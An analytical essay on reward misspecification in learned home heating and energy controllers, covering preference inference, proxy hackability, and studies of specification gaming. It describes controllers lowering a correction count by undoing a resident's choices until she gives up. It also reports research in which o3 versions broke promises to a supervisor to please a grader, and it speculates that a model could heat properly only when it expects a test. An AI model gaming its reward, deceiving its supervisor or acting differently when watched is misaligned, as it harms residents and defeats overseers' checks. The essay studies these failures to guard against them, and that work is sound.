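Q-learning changed the temperature in about 2% of steps, while people voted for a change roughly 30% of the time. This suggests that it often failed to act when people wanted a change, although Ihianle and colleagues describe it as intervening only when necessary. Its actions matched 69% of the votes, almost entirely because "no change" was the most common vote. A controller that never changed the temperature would have had a kappa of exactly 0, slightly better than Q-learning's, but Ihianle and colleagues didn't include one in their comparison.

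This behaviour follows from the reward. Suppose one more degree of warmth would raise the predicted probability of comfort from 0.67 to 0.75, and that the weights subtract 0.05 for the degree and 0.05 for changing the action. The change would lower the total reward by 0.02, so the controller leaves the person cold.

The deep Q-network agreed best with the votes, yet it earned the same reward as Q-learning, which behaved completely differently. Comparison with the votes is slightly biased against controllers that act often. People voted with no controller running, so if a controller has already cooled the simulated room, "no change" may be right even where the recorded vote was "cooler". This bias hardly affects Q-learning, which had changed almost nothing.

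The experiment measured success by a model's predictions of comfort. The same model supplied the reward, so a controller could earn a high reward and a high comfort score by exploiting the model's errors. The dataset had no indoor air temperatures or thermostat settings, and no heater ran during the experiment. Ihianle and colleagues state that their results don't demonstrate temperature control or energy savings in a real building.

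### One log, several residents

The robot and the scheduler both relied on the assumption that people are good at acting on their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without that assumption. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward R, which is what she wants, and a *planner* p, which is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

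Take a resident who keeps her bedroom at 24°C all winter. Each of these explanations predicts her behaviour perfectly:

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| A bedroom at 24°C | Sensibly |
| Nothing in particular | She would do the same whatever she wanted |
| 1 point for doing what she in fact does, 0 for anything else | She takes the best immediate reward |
| To lose a point for doing what she in fact does | She picks the worst option every time |

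The reward in the third row is essentially the one Mirra and colleagues gave their shutter program. A designer who rewards habit in effect assumes that the resident never makes a mistake, because the reward defines whatever she does as best.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what she would do in every situation. They show that preferring the simplest explanation fails too, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A few extra lines added to any program containing her true wants and her true planner can compute what she does and award a point for it. The empty explanation in the third row is therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation. Putting a minus sign in front of both her wants and her planner also adds almost nothing to the length, and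 gives an explanation in which she wants the exact opposite.

They also argue, without a proof, that the true explanation is longer than the empty ones because it has to specify how much each bias distorts each decision, which the empty ones leave out. If this is right, a search for the simplest explanation would favour the empty explanations over the true one.

This result rules out inference without assumptions, which nobody needs to attempt in a home. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. For a lamp, "she presses the switch because she wants light" is a fairly safe one. For a thermostat, it is riskier to assume that people want the temperature they select, since some set 80°F hoping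 to heat the house faster. The result is a good reason for designers to write down which assumption they made.

Separating wishes from mistakes is also risky because, as Armstrong and Mindermann show, a system that models a person as acting against her own interests can score higher by taking the decision away from her. If a controller infers that the resident wants 21°C and that she turns the heating up to 24°C by mistake, it can score higher by ignoring the dial.

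### The dial out of reach

The resident may also have had no choice. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packet is the only one she noticed. A robot that models her as having compared it with the cheaper, larger bag will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

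In a home, the dial may simply be too high on the wall. Suppose a resident uses a wheelchair, the heating keeps the room at 24°C, and she would like 21°C but can't reach the thermostat. The controller starts out thinking that she is equally likely to prefer either temperature. Like many inference methods, it assumes that people usually but not always pick the better option:

P(choice) = e^(β × reward of that choice) / Σ e^(β × reward of each option)

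The sum covers every option she had, and β is how reliably she chooses well. Suppose β times the difference in reward between the two temperatures is 2. If the controller's model includes both temperatures as options, it predicts that someone who likes 24°C will leave the dial alone on 88% of evenings, and someone who likes 21°C on 12%. Starting from even odds, the probability that she likes 24°C is 88% after one evening of leaving the dial alone. After ten such evenings, the odds are e²⁰ to 1, or nearly half a billion to one.

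If the controller's model included the fact that she couldn't reach the dial, the sum would contain only one option, leaving the dial alone, which would have a probability of 100% whichever temperature she preferred. The controller would therefore still assign even odds after ten evenings or a thousand.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated people in small grid worlds, where a path to a goal might cross lava. In most runs, being wrong about the person's options didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. They also proved that certain kinds of error cancel out on average. The worst losses came when the robot's model included an option better than any the person really had, and also left out some of her real options.

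The resident would be in that position if she could reach a button that boosts the heating to 26°C. If she chose 24°C over 26°C every evening, that would be mild evidence that she wants the room cooler. A controller whose model left out the button and included a 21°C option would treat the same choice as evidence that she wants it warmer.

This happens in less extreme forms in real buildings. Some office workers in Balaji and colleagues' study had no thermostat in their room, and an inference program given only the thermostat log would have classified them as satisfied.

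If the person does something the robot considered impossible, the robot's mistake is easy to catch, and Freedman and colleagues say it should fall back on a safe default. Someone opening a window in January while the heating is on would be a good trigger, if the window has a sensor.

### Asking, and looking around

A controller with only weak evidence could at least track its uncertainty. Ramachandran and Amir proposed computing a probability for every possible reward function instead of settling on one. This would help with the all-zero reward and the many others that fit the same data, because the probabilities would show that the data can't distinguish between them, but not with the dial, where the probabilities are wrong and the controller becomes more certain every night.

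One kind of feedback can fill gaps left by another. Freedman and colleagues list demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, spoken language and the state of the world, all of which fit the formula above because each is a choice among options. Someone who can't reach a dial can still say that she is too hot. But the controller has to know which options she had before it combines the evidence. Suppose a complaint is e² (about seven) times as likely from someone who prefers 21°C as from someone who likes the heat. If the controller has assumed the wrong options for ten evenings, one complaint only reduces the odds that she likes the heat from e²⁰ to e¹⁸, or about 66 million to one. With the right options, the same complaint raises the probability that she wants the room cooler from 50% to 88%.

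Asking the resident directly is simpler, and language models have made it much easier. *Large Language Model Interface for Home Energy Management Systems* (Michelon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that asks residents when they come and go and what minimum and maximum temperatures they want. It turns their sometimes vague answers into settings for an ordinary optimiser. In *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) built an agent that turns everyday requests into schedules for several appliances, using half-hourly electricity prices. They tested five language models against a conventional optimiser. When requests conflicted with the constraints, a cheap schedule wasn't always safe or feasible, so they want a separate, fixed program to check every schedule before any appliance acts on it.

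A system that accepts spoken wishes may still ignore them. *Energy Vision–Language–Action* (2026) provides a way to check, by changing the resident's stated objective while keeping conditions in the home the same. If the system plans the same battery use whether she asks for lower bills or less battery wear, her request did not affect the plan.

People's answers can also be unreliable. The MavHome resident asked for rules that sometimes did things he didn't want, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that what people say about their values changes with the order of the questions. Still, a system would learn more from asking the woman who can't reach the dial even a badly worded question than from observing her for many evenings.

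The state of a home is also evidence of what the resident wants, and it can be observed without asking her. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) starts from the idea that people have already arranged their homes to suit themselves. If a vase stands intact in a narrow passage, someone has been walking around it, so the resident probably doesn't want it broken. Dust on the vase is much weaker evidence of her preferences, because dust settles whether or not she wants it to.

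Their method considers the ways she could have acted before the robot arrived, and looks for the reward that makes the present state of the room most likely. This handles unreachable things correctly. If the vase stands far from anywhere she walks, its survival is weak evidence that she cares about it, because she was unlikely to have broken it anyway. Likewise, the setting of a thermostat she can't reach is weak evidence of what she prefers. But the robot can make that allowance only if it knows how the home works and what she is able to do, and Shah and Krasheninnikov had tested the method only in small grid worlds where the robot already knew this.

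A room also shows what its owner did, which may not be what she wanted. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that a robot won't infer a wish for tidiness from a messy room, even if its instructions are to clean. Ideally, they say, the robot would notice the conflict and ask. In their experiments, they instead added the inferred reward to the specified one and had to choose a weight λ to balance the two.

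### Rewards written by a language model

Language models can also write the reward function. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes Eureka, an NVIDIA system that gives a language model the simulated environment's code and has it write a batch of reward functions in Python. Eureka trains a controller on the candidates, reports the results to the language model, and asks for improved versions of the most promising ones. It needs a *fitness function*, an existing measure of success, to decide which are promising. For a home, somebody would have to supply that measure, and a count of overrides would again miss people who have given up overriding the system.

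Some newer methods use comparisons. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a system called R\* adjusts the numbers in its written rewards to fit preferences between pairs of short recordings. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring recording A to recording B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If residents preferred a cool evening to a warm one 73% of the time, the cool evening would be worth 1 unit more, and at 95%, about 3 units more. This is a much better way to set a constant than trial and error. But the model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose, so someone who always picks the lit hall will appear to care enormously, even if they only slightly prefer it. And in R\*, the preferences come from programs written by a language model. If a designer used R\* for heating without asking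 any residents, the constants would reflect those generated preferences, which may not match what the residents like.

Building researchers have already tried rewards written by language models, as Zaregarizi and Yavari did in their simulated district. They drew their comfort profiles from a database of 13,440 votes by real people, which is better evidence than a language model's estimate. However, those people were voting on the rooms they were in at the time, and nobody lived in the simulated buildings to say whether the new settings suited them.

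## What specification gaming adds to the picture

In 2017, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Krakovna and colleagues, who had collected about 60 such examples, point out that a fuller reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer who pictures the arm lifting the block can easily forget to specify that the block should stay the right way up.

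A penalty for corrections leaves out similar conditions. Fewer corrections should mean less time in the cold if the resident is at home and turns up the heating when she feels cold, as the designer assumes. But the number of corrections also falls if she goes out or stops touching the dial.

### Three ways to lower the count

If we ignore accidental presses, the chance of a correction in a ten-minute slot is

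P(correction) = P(at home) × P(uncomfortable, if at home) × P(presses, if at home and uncomfortable)

A good controller lowers only the middle factor. The penalty depends on the product, so it gives the same credit for lowering any of them. The numbers below are invented:

| Policy | At home | Uncomfortable, if at home | Presses, if uncomfortable | Chance of a correction | At home and uncomfortable |
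|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat well | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.072 | 0.09 |
| Make the room unpleasant, so she goes out | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.12 |
| Undo her corrections until she gives up | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.54 |

Undoing her corrections earns the best score but leaves her at home and uncomfortable in 54% of all slots, six times as many as heating well does. An energy penalty would probably widen the gap, since a cold room also saves gas.

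A controller could find these policies only if it had the right actions available and enough time. To heat well, it needs a thermometer and control of the heater. The results appear within an hour or so, and every evening provides more data.

The controller needs no extra equipment to drive her out, but it has to look further ahead. While she is at home, the unpleasant room leads to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 corrections per slot, against 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the well-heated one. The unpleasant room reduces corrections only once she has left. A controller that detects she is at home and ignores future rewards (a discount factor of zero) would therefore heat the room. One that plans a few hours ahead could learn to drive her out if she tends to leave the same evening.

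To wear her down, the controller must be allowed to change a setting she has just chosen, and it must give weight to rewards far in the future. Before she gives up, she presses 80% of the time she is uncomfortable, so the chance of a correction is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432. That is 0.360 more than with good heating, while the later reduction is only 0.018 per slot. Each day of conflict therefore takes 20 days to offset. If she takes two weeks to give up, the controller needs another 280 days to make up for the extra corrections. As in the jumper example, this strategy increases total discounted reward only for a controller that barely discounts the future, here with a γ above about 0.99998 per decision.

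However, a manufacturer could accidentally train even a controller with no foresight to heat badly. Suppose it trains a new controller on records from homes where people gave up correcting the heating long ago. In those records, a badly heated room brings 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 corrections per slot when someone is at home, compared with 0.08 in well-heated homes, so the controller would learn that bad heating leads to fewer corrections. The same thing could happen if the company chose between two versions of its software by counting corrections in the second year.

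Some published rewards also make an empty building cheaper by design. Mulero Martínez, Arregi Goikolea and colleagues, in *Designing a generalised reward for Building Energy Management Reinforcement Learning agents*, recommend dropping the comfort term when nobody is in and suggest weakening it when few people are. *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) uses a reward of this kind:

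R = −ρ × λ_E × power − (1 − ρ) × λ_P × PPD × [someone is in] × [PPD above 20]

PPD is the percentage of people Fanger's formula predicts will be dissatisfied, and ρ and the λs are weights. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Like the Neurothermostat's cost formula, this formula sensibly ignores discomfort in an empty building, but it can also make it worthwhile for the controller to drive people out. Simulated occupants who follow a fixed timetable can't leave early, as real occupants can, so a controller trained on them would never discover this strategy.

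### When a stand-in is safe

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues worked out when a designer can safely optimise a proxy. They call two rewards *hackable* if some pair of policies, π and π′, comes out in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

The correction penalty and the resident's comfort are a hackable pair of reward functions, because they rank two policies in opposite orders by expected total reward, J. Wearing the resident down until she makes fewer corrections has a higher J than heating the home well under the correction penalty, but a lower J when the reward is her comfort.

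Their main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe, because no improvement in the proxy makes the owner worse off. If the designer rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the second robot. Roughly, a designer can safely leave things out if together they matter no more than any single thing the reward includes. A penalty for corrections leaves out every hour in which the resident is uncomfortable but doesn't press anything, and those hours could easily matter more than the hours in which she does.

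Skalse and colleagues then prove a much stricter result for controllers that can choose actions with any probabilities. The only safe proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rate every policy the same, which are useless. This is because the total proxy reward and the total true reward both depend linearly on how often the controller takes each action in each state. On a graph of these frequencies, each reward has its own set of parallel contour lines. Unless the two sets line up, some small change in behaviour raises one total while lowering the other. Considering only policies that score nearly the best on the proxy doesn't remove this conflict.

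The result is less restrictive for a finite set of policies, such as those of a controller that never randomises and faces a limited number of situations. As long as the policies don't all behave alike, there is a safe proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. But the theorem doesn't establish whether −1 per correction is safe. Finite sets can also be enormous. The espresso controller had two actions in each of 9,216 situations, which allows 2^9,216 policies, a number with 2,775 digits.

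The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Two rewards count as hackable even if the only policies they rank differently are ones no learner would find, or if the difference is trivial. The theorems show that designers can't rely on a proxy being safe in principle, but experiments are needed to measure how often learners exploit one.

### Stronger learners and worse results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward. With five of the nine rewards, larger networks scored worse on the true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, as the network switched to a different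 kind of behaviour.

In one traffic task, a network controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true goal was short journeys, but the flawed reward was average speed. Smaller networks merged the cars, which slightly slowed the traffic already on the highway. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp and never merged them, so the highway traffic sped up. The reward improved because the controller had stopped serving the people on the ramp, much as the espresso machine's record looked better when people gave up on coffee.

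Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. In traffic, finer control of acceleration left the flawed reward about the same and lowered the true one. More COVID testing, which gave the controller better information, also tended to lower the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one.

In most cases, the flawed reward and the true reward were strongly correlated, even in the behaviour of networks that had learned to exploit the difference. Similarly, the designer of a home controller might defend a correction penalty by showing that residents usually press the button when they are uncomfortable. That pattern can hold on ordinary evenings and still fail under the policy that the controller finds by searching for fewer presses.

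Five out of nine doesn't estimate how often ordinary designers get rewards wrong, because Pan and colleagues built the flaws in on purpose. One of the five is also debatable. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they defined the true goal as low cost for a patient with little money. A patient less concerned about cost might have preferred the result. In one version of Riverraid, larger networks mostly did better on both rewards, although some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

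### Experts who score one moment at a time

Pan and colleagues put flaws in their rewards deliberately, but experts also write flawed rewards when trying to write good ones. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to design a reward for a simple game. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

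Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Sixteen of the 30 chose rewards under which the best policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each number looks reasonable by itself, but under all four the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step and never eating.

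Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants judged how good each state was in isolation, while the program maximises the sum of rewards over time. Only about 30% mentioned how rewards would add up. Most participants were students who had an hour to work on a toy problem, so the failure rate may be different for professionals with months to spend. But the toy problem had only four numbers to get right, and a real home has many more.

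A heating designer could easily make the same mistake by giving +1 each time a room goes from cold to comfortable. Each of those changes deserves a reward when considered alone. But over an evening, the controller earns 1 if it warms the room once and keeps it warm, and 4 if it lets the room cool and rewarms it three times.

This particular mistake has a known solution, *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. The designer gives each state a score Φ and pays a bonus of

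γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

If Φ is 1 for a comfortable room and 0 for a cold one, the bonus is γ for warming the room and −1 for letting it cool. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses always add up to −Φ(starting state), so the system gains nothing by letting the room cool and warming it again. The bonus can speed up learning without changing which policy is best, but it can't fix the reward it is added to. A penalty for corrections would still have the same three factors.

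Booth and colleagues also found that a reward can suit one learning program and fail with another. In a larger computer experiment, they ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a Q-learner did with them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking. A manufacturer that tunes its constants by trial and error may need to tune them again from scratch after updating the algorithm.

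### What the resident expected

The researchers in these experiments could identify a bad reward because they had written down the true one, which nobody has done for a home. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) defines a misspecified reward without reference to a true one. A person writes a reward because she expects it to lead to certain behaviour. If the machine's best policy under that reward violates her expectations, the reward is misspecified.

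They express an expectation as a set of states and a limit on how often the machine should reach them. For the heating, the resident might expect to be at home in at least 80% of slots, and at home and uncomfortable in at most 10%. Good heating satisfies both limits, at 90% and 9%. Driving her out breaks both, at 30% and 12%. Wearing her down satisfies the first but far exceeds the second, at 54%. Neither limit counts corrections, so a controller can't satisfy the limits by discouraging her from making them.

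Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that sometimes no single reward works. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the person believes the reverse. Any reward she accepts as correct will make the machine press the wrong switch. The problem depends on rewarding the press itself. A reward for reaching the safe state would work whichever switch led there, which supports Knox and colleagues' advice to measure outcomes instead of methods.

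### Models that side with their grader

The learners in these studies were small programs with no model of where their rewards came from. Large language models can have beliefs about the *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers, and may learn to give answers they expect it to score highly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

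A model that follows its developers behaves the same as one that follows its grader as long as the developers and the grader agree. To tell the two apart, the team trained one copy of a model on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another copy on documents implying the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

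They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it expected honesty to score well, and far less honest when it expected the opposite. In a separate test of coding style, Højmark and colleagues compared a model with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The trained version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, against 33 for the original. This is strong evidence that training on rewards can make a model pursue high scores for their own sake, although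 the released o3 had further training and may behave differently.

A thermostat with a table of Q-values can't do this, because it has no concept of a grader. The finding is more relevant to the language-model agents that researchers have begun connecting to home energy systems. If such an agent came to believe that its maker judged it by the number of corrections, it could work out in advance that a discouraged resident makes fewer of them, without 280 days of trial and error. Nobody has tested a home agent for this, and Højmark and colleagues' method would be a good way to do it.

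### Evidence from buildings

Nobody seems to have published a clear case of a learned heating or lighting controller gaming its reward in a home. The nearest cases involve ordinary trade-offs, a sensor error, and a battery controlled by planning instead of learning.

Researchers report controllers that give up comfort to save energy. *PIRS* (2026) warns that a badly designed reward can cause this. In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024), a learned controller for a simulated data centre earned a higher average reward than a rule-based one while apparently breaking the temperature limits more, mostly by small amounts. The paper calls this "ultimately profitable for the agent". But the designers had given energy and comfort equal weight, and the controller made the trade-off that this weighting rewarded. It didn't find a loophole, so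 if the designers dislike the result, they chose the wrong weighting.

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DeepMind describes BCOOLER, a learned controller that ran the cooling in two real commercial facilities and cut energy use by about 9% in one and 13% in the other. The main supply water had to stay at or below 45°F. The sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply, so setting the chiller to 45°F gave a main reading of 43°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F and saved energy.

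DeepMind counts this as an improvement, and it is one if the main sensor was accurate. But if that sensor was reading 2°F too low, the water was really at 47°F and the controller had exploited a faulty instrument to get around a limit. BCOOLER would have behaved the same way in either case, because it had only the sensor readings. Someone would have to check the sensors against a third thermometer to find out which case it was.

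The clearest example of gaming comes from home batteries. Ellman and Xiao (2019), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines*, simulated a Honolulu home with solar panels and two Tesla Powerwalls. The utility paid the home for using less power between 5 and 9 pm on certain days. It measured the reduction against a baseline, the home's average use in the same hours on earlier ordinary days. The scheduler could earn more by cutting use on the chosen days or by raising it on the earlier ordinary days.

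| Monthly payment | Baseline | Use on chosen days | Apparent reduction | Share due to a higher baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 kW | 0.1 kW | 0.0 kW | – |
| $2 per kW | 1.1 kW | −0.4 kW | 1.5 kW | 66% |
| $10 per kW | 4.8 kW | −1.7 kW | 6.4 kW | 73% |

Negative use means the home was sending power to the grid. At the higher payment, the home appeared to save 6.4 kW, but nearly three quarters of that came from using more power on other evenings. Ellman and Xiao's program planned its schedule from a model of the payments, so it didn't have to learn this strategy by trial and error. A learner maximising the same payments would have the same incentive. Wang and Tang (2020), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs*, treated the customer's choice as a Markov decision process and found the same pattern of overuse on ordinary days.

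Ellman and Xiao cite randomised trials and legal settlements as evidence that human customers manipulate their baselines too. Doing so by hand takes effort and may be uncomfortable, whereas a battery can do it every evening without the owner noticing. Here the resident gains at the utility's expense, but the same scheduler would work against the resident if its reward depended on how rarely she complained.

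The lack of cases from learned home controllers is weak evidence that they don't game their rewards. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers had tested most learned heating and cooling controllers only in simulation, and lists a single room, one office floor and 20 houses among the exceptions. Simulated occupants usually can't move out or become discouraged. Many studies also judge a controller by the reward it was trained on, or something very close to it, so a controller that games its reward would score well.

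Many current designs don't count corrections. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) penalises each degree that any of eight zones is below 20°C or above 26°C, whether or not anyone is in. A controller can't improve that score by driving people out or discouraging them, so two of the three factors disappear. But the score treats 20°C as perfect for everyone, and in winter the energy penalty will push every room towards it.

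### Few actions and easy corrections

The best reason not to worry about gaming is that a home device can do very little, and the resident can reverse what it does. Mozer makes the same argument about mistakes in general, and for a single lamp it is convincing. A lamp is unlikely to drive anyone out of the house, and a controller with a zero discount factor won't give up immediate reward to discourage the resident. Pan and colleagues also found that less capable learners did less damage. Badly chosen constants are much more likely to cause trouble.

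The argument gets weaker as controllers take over more of the home. A single learner controlling all 22 banks of lights in Mozer's house, with 16 levels each, would have about 3 × 10²⁶ possible combinations. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, BCOOLER had about ten million candidate actions at each step before its limits removed most of them. Having more combinations makes it harder for a designer to anticipate every undesirable one, though it doesn't necessarily create more loopholes.

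New kinds of action may matter more than the number of actions. An agent that can send messages could reduce presses by telling the resident that the heating is already at the recommended setting. The message might inform her or talk her out of a reasonable complaint, and the correction count would fall in both cases.

The controller's mistakes are also reversible only as long as the resident keeps correcting them. Each time the controller undoes her correction, she can make it again in a second, so a single mistake matters little. The harm comes when, after a hundred such mistakes, she decides that correcting them isn't worth the trouble.

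### Remedies and their evidence

One proposal is *inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The machine treats the reward as a clue to what the designer wanted. It assumes that the reward leads to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind, and becomes uncertain elsewhere. A designer who wrote −1 per correction was probably picturing a resident who uses the dial. If a home sits at 15°C for a month and nobody touches the thermostat, the controller gets a perfect score, but one using inverse reward design would recognise the situation as unfamiliar and could ask.

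Booth and colleagues' experiment supports the assumption behind this. Of their 30 participants, 25 wrote rewards that worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 wrote rewards that also worked when the two were in opposite corners. Most rewards were good evidence of what the designer wanted in easy cases but were unreliable as instructions for hard ones.

The evidence that machines can use the clue well is thinner. Mechergui and Sreedharan built a program that works out which states the person might want the machine to reach or avoid, looks for a policy that satisfies all of these possible wishes, and asks a question when it can't find one. In five kinds of simulated grid, it needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average and then violated no expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which asked nothing, violated between 0.9 and 6. Asking did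 better, but this wasn't a fair test of the original method, because Mechergui and Sreedharan left out its main inference step. Their program was also given exactly what the person believed about the task, and the simulated person always answered correctly. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) extends the approach to steps that the person never mentioned, but a home system would still need information about what its resident believes.

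Hard limits have better evidence because engineers have used them in real buildings. BCOOLER discards any action that breaks a limit on its settings. It also predicts the effects of the remaining actions and discards those likely to push a sensor reading out of bounds, with a wider margin when its predictions are uncertain. If no action is left, it hands control back to the building's old rule-based system. Operators can switch it off at any time, and it can't switch itself back on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the evidence still comes from two live experiments, not a long-term rollout.

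BCOOLER can guarantee only the limits on its own settings. Limits on sensor readings depend on predictions, which can be wrong. The same is true in a home. "Never change a setting within four hours of the resident choosing it" is a limit on actions, so a programmer can enforce it completely, and it would block the most direct way of wearing her down. "Keep the living room above 18°C when she is in" depends on the weather, the boiler and the motion sensor. "Don't make her want to leave" can't be written as a limit. Limits are therefore a good defence against loopholes someone has thought of, but BCOOLER's sensors show that even a clear limit is only as reliable as the sensor used to check it.

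To catch the rest, somebody has to check results that the controller isn't trained on. Skalse and colleagues recommend validating a learned policy before using it. Pan and colleagues tried to automate the check by measuring how far a new policy's actions differed from those of a trusted one. Each detector did well on some tasks but picked out the bad policy less than 60% of the time on at least one other, where guessing would give 50%. Difference alone is a poor warning sign because a policy can also be unusual because it is better.

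Asking the residents would be more direct. The manufacturer could send a resident ten short questions at random times when she is at home, asking whether she is comfortable, and keep the answers out of the reward. In a well-heated home, where she is uncomfortable 10% of the time, the chance of four or more complaints is about 1%. In the home that wore her down, where she is uncomfortable 60% of the time, the chance is about 95%. The test would miss the unpleasant room nearly 40% of the time, but the motion sensors would show her presence at home falling from 90% of slots to 30%. A new job or a new partner could also explain that fall, so somebody would have to ask her about it too.

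Ten questions are few enough to be worth asking, since they separate three policies that differ by less than two corrections in a hundred slots. The check works only while the answers stay out of training. If the manufacturer uses them to choose its software, a version that pesters people until they say they are comfortable will do well. If the controller is a language model that can recognise the questions as a test, Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that it may heat the house properly only on the days it expects the questions.
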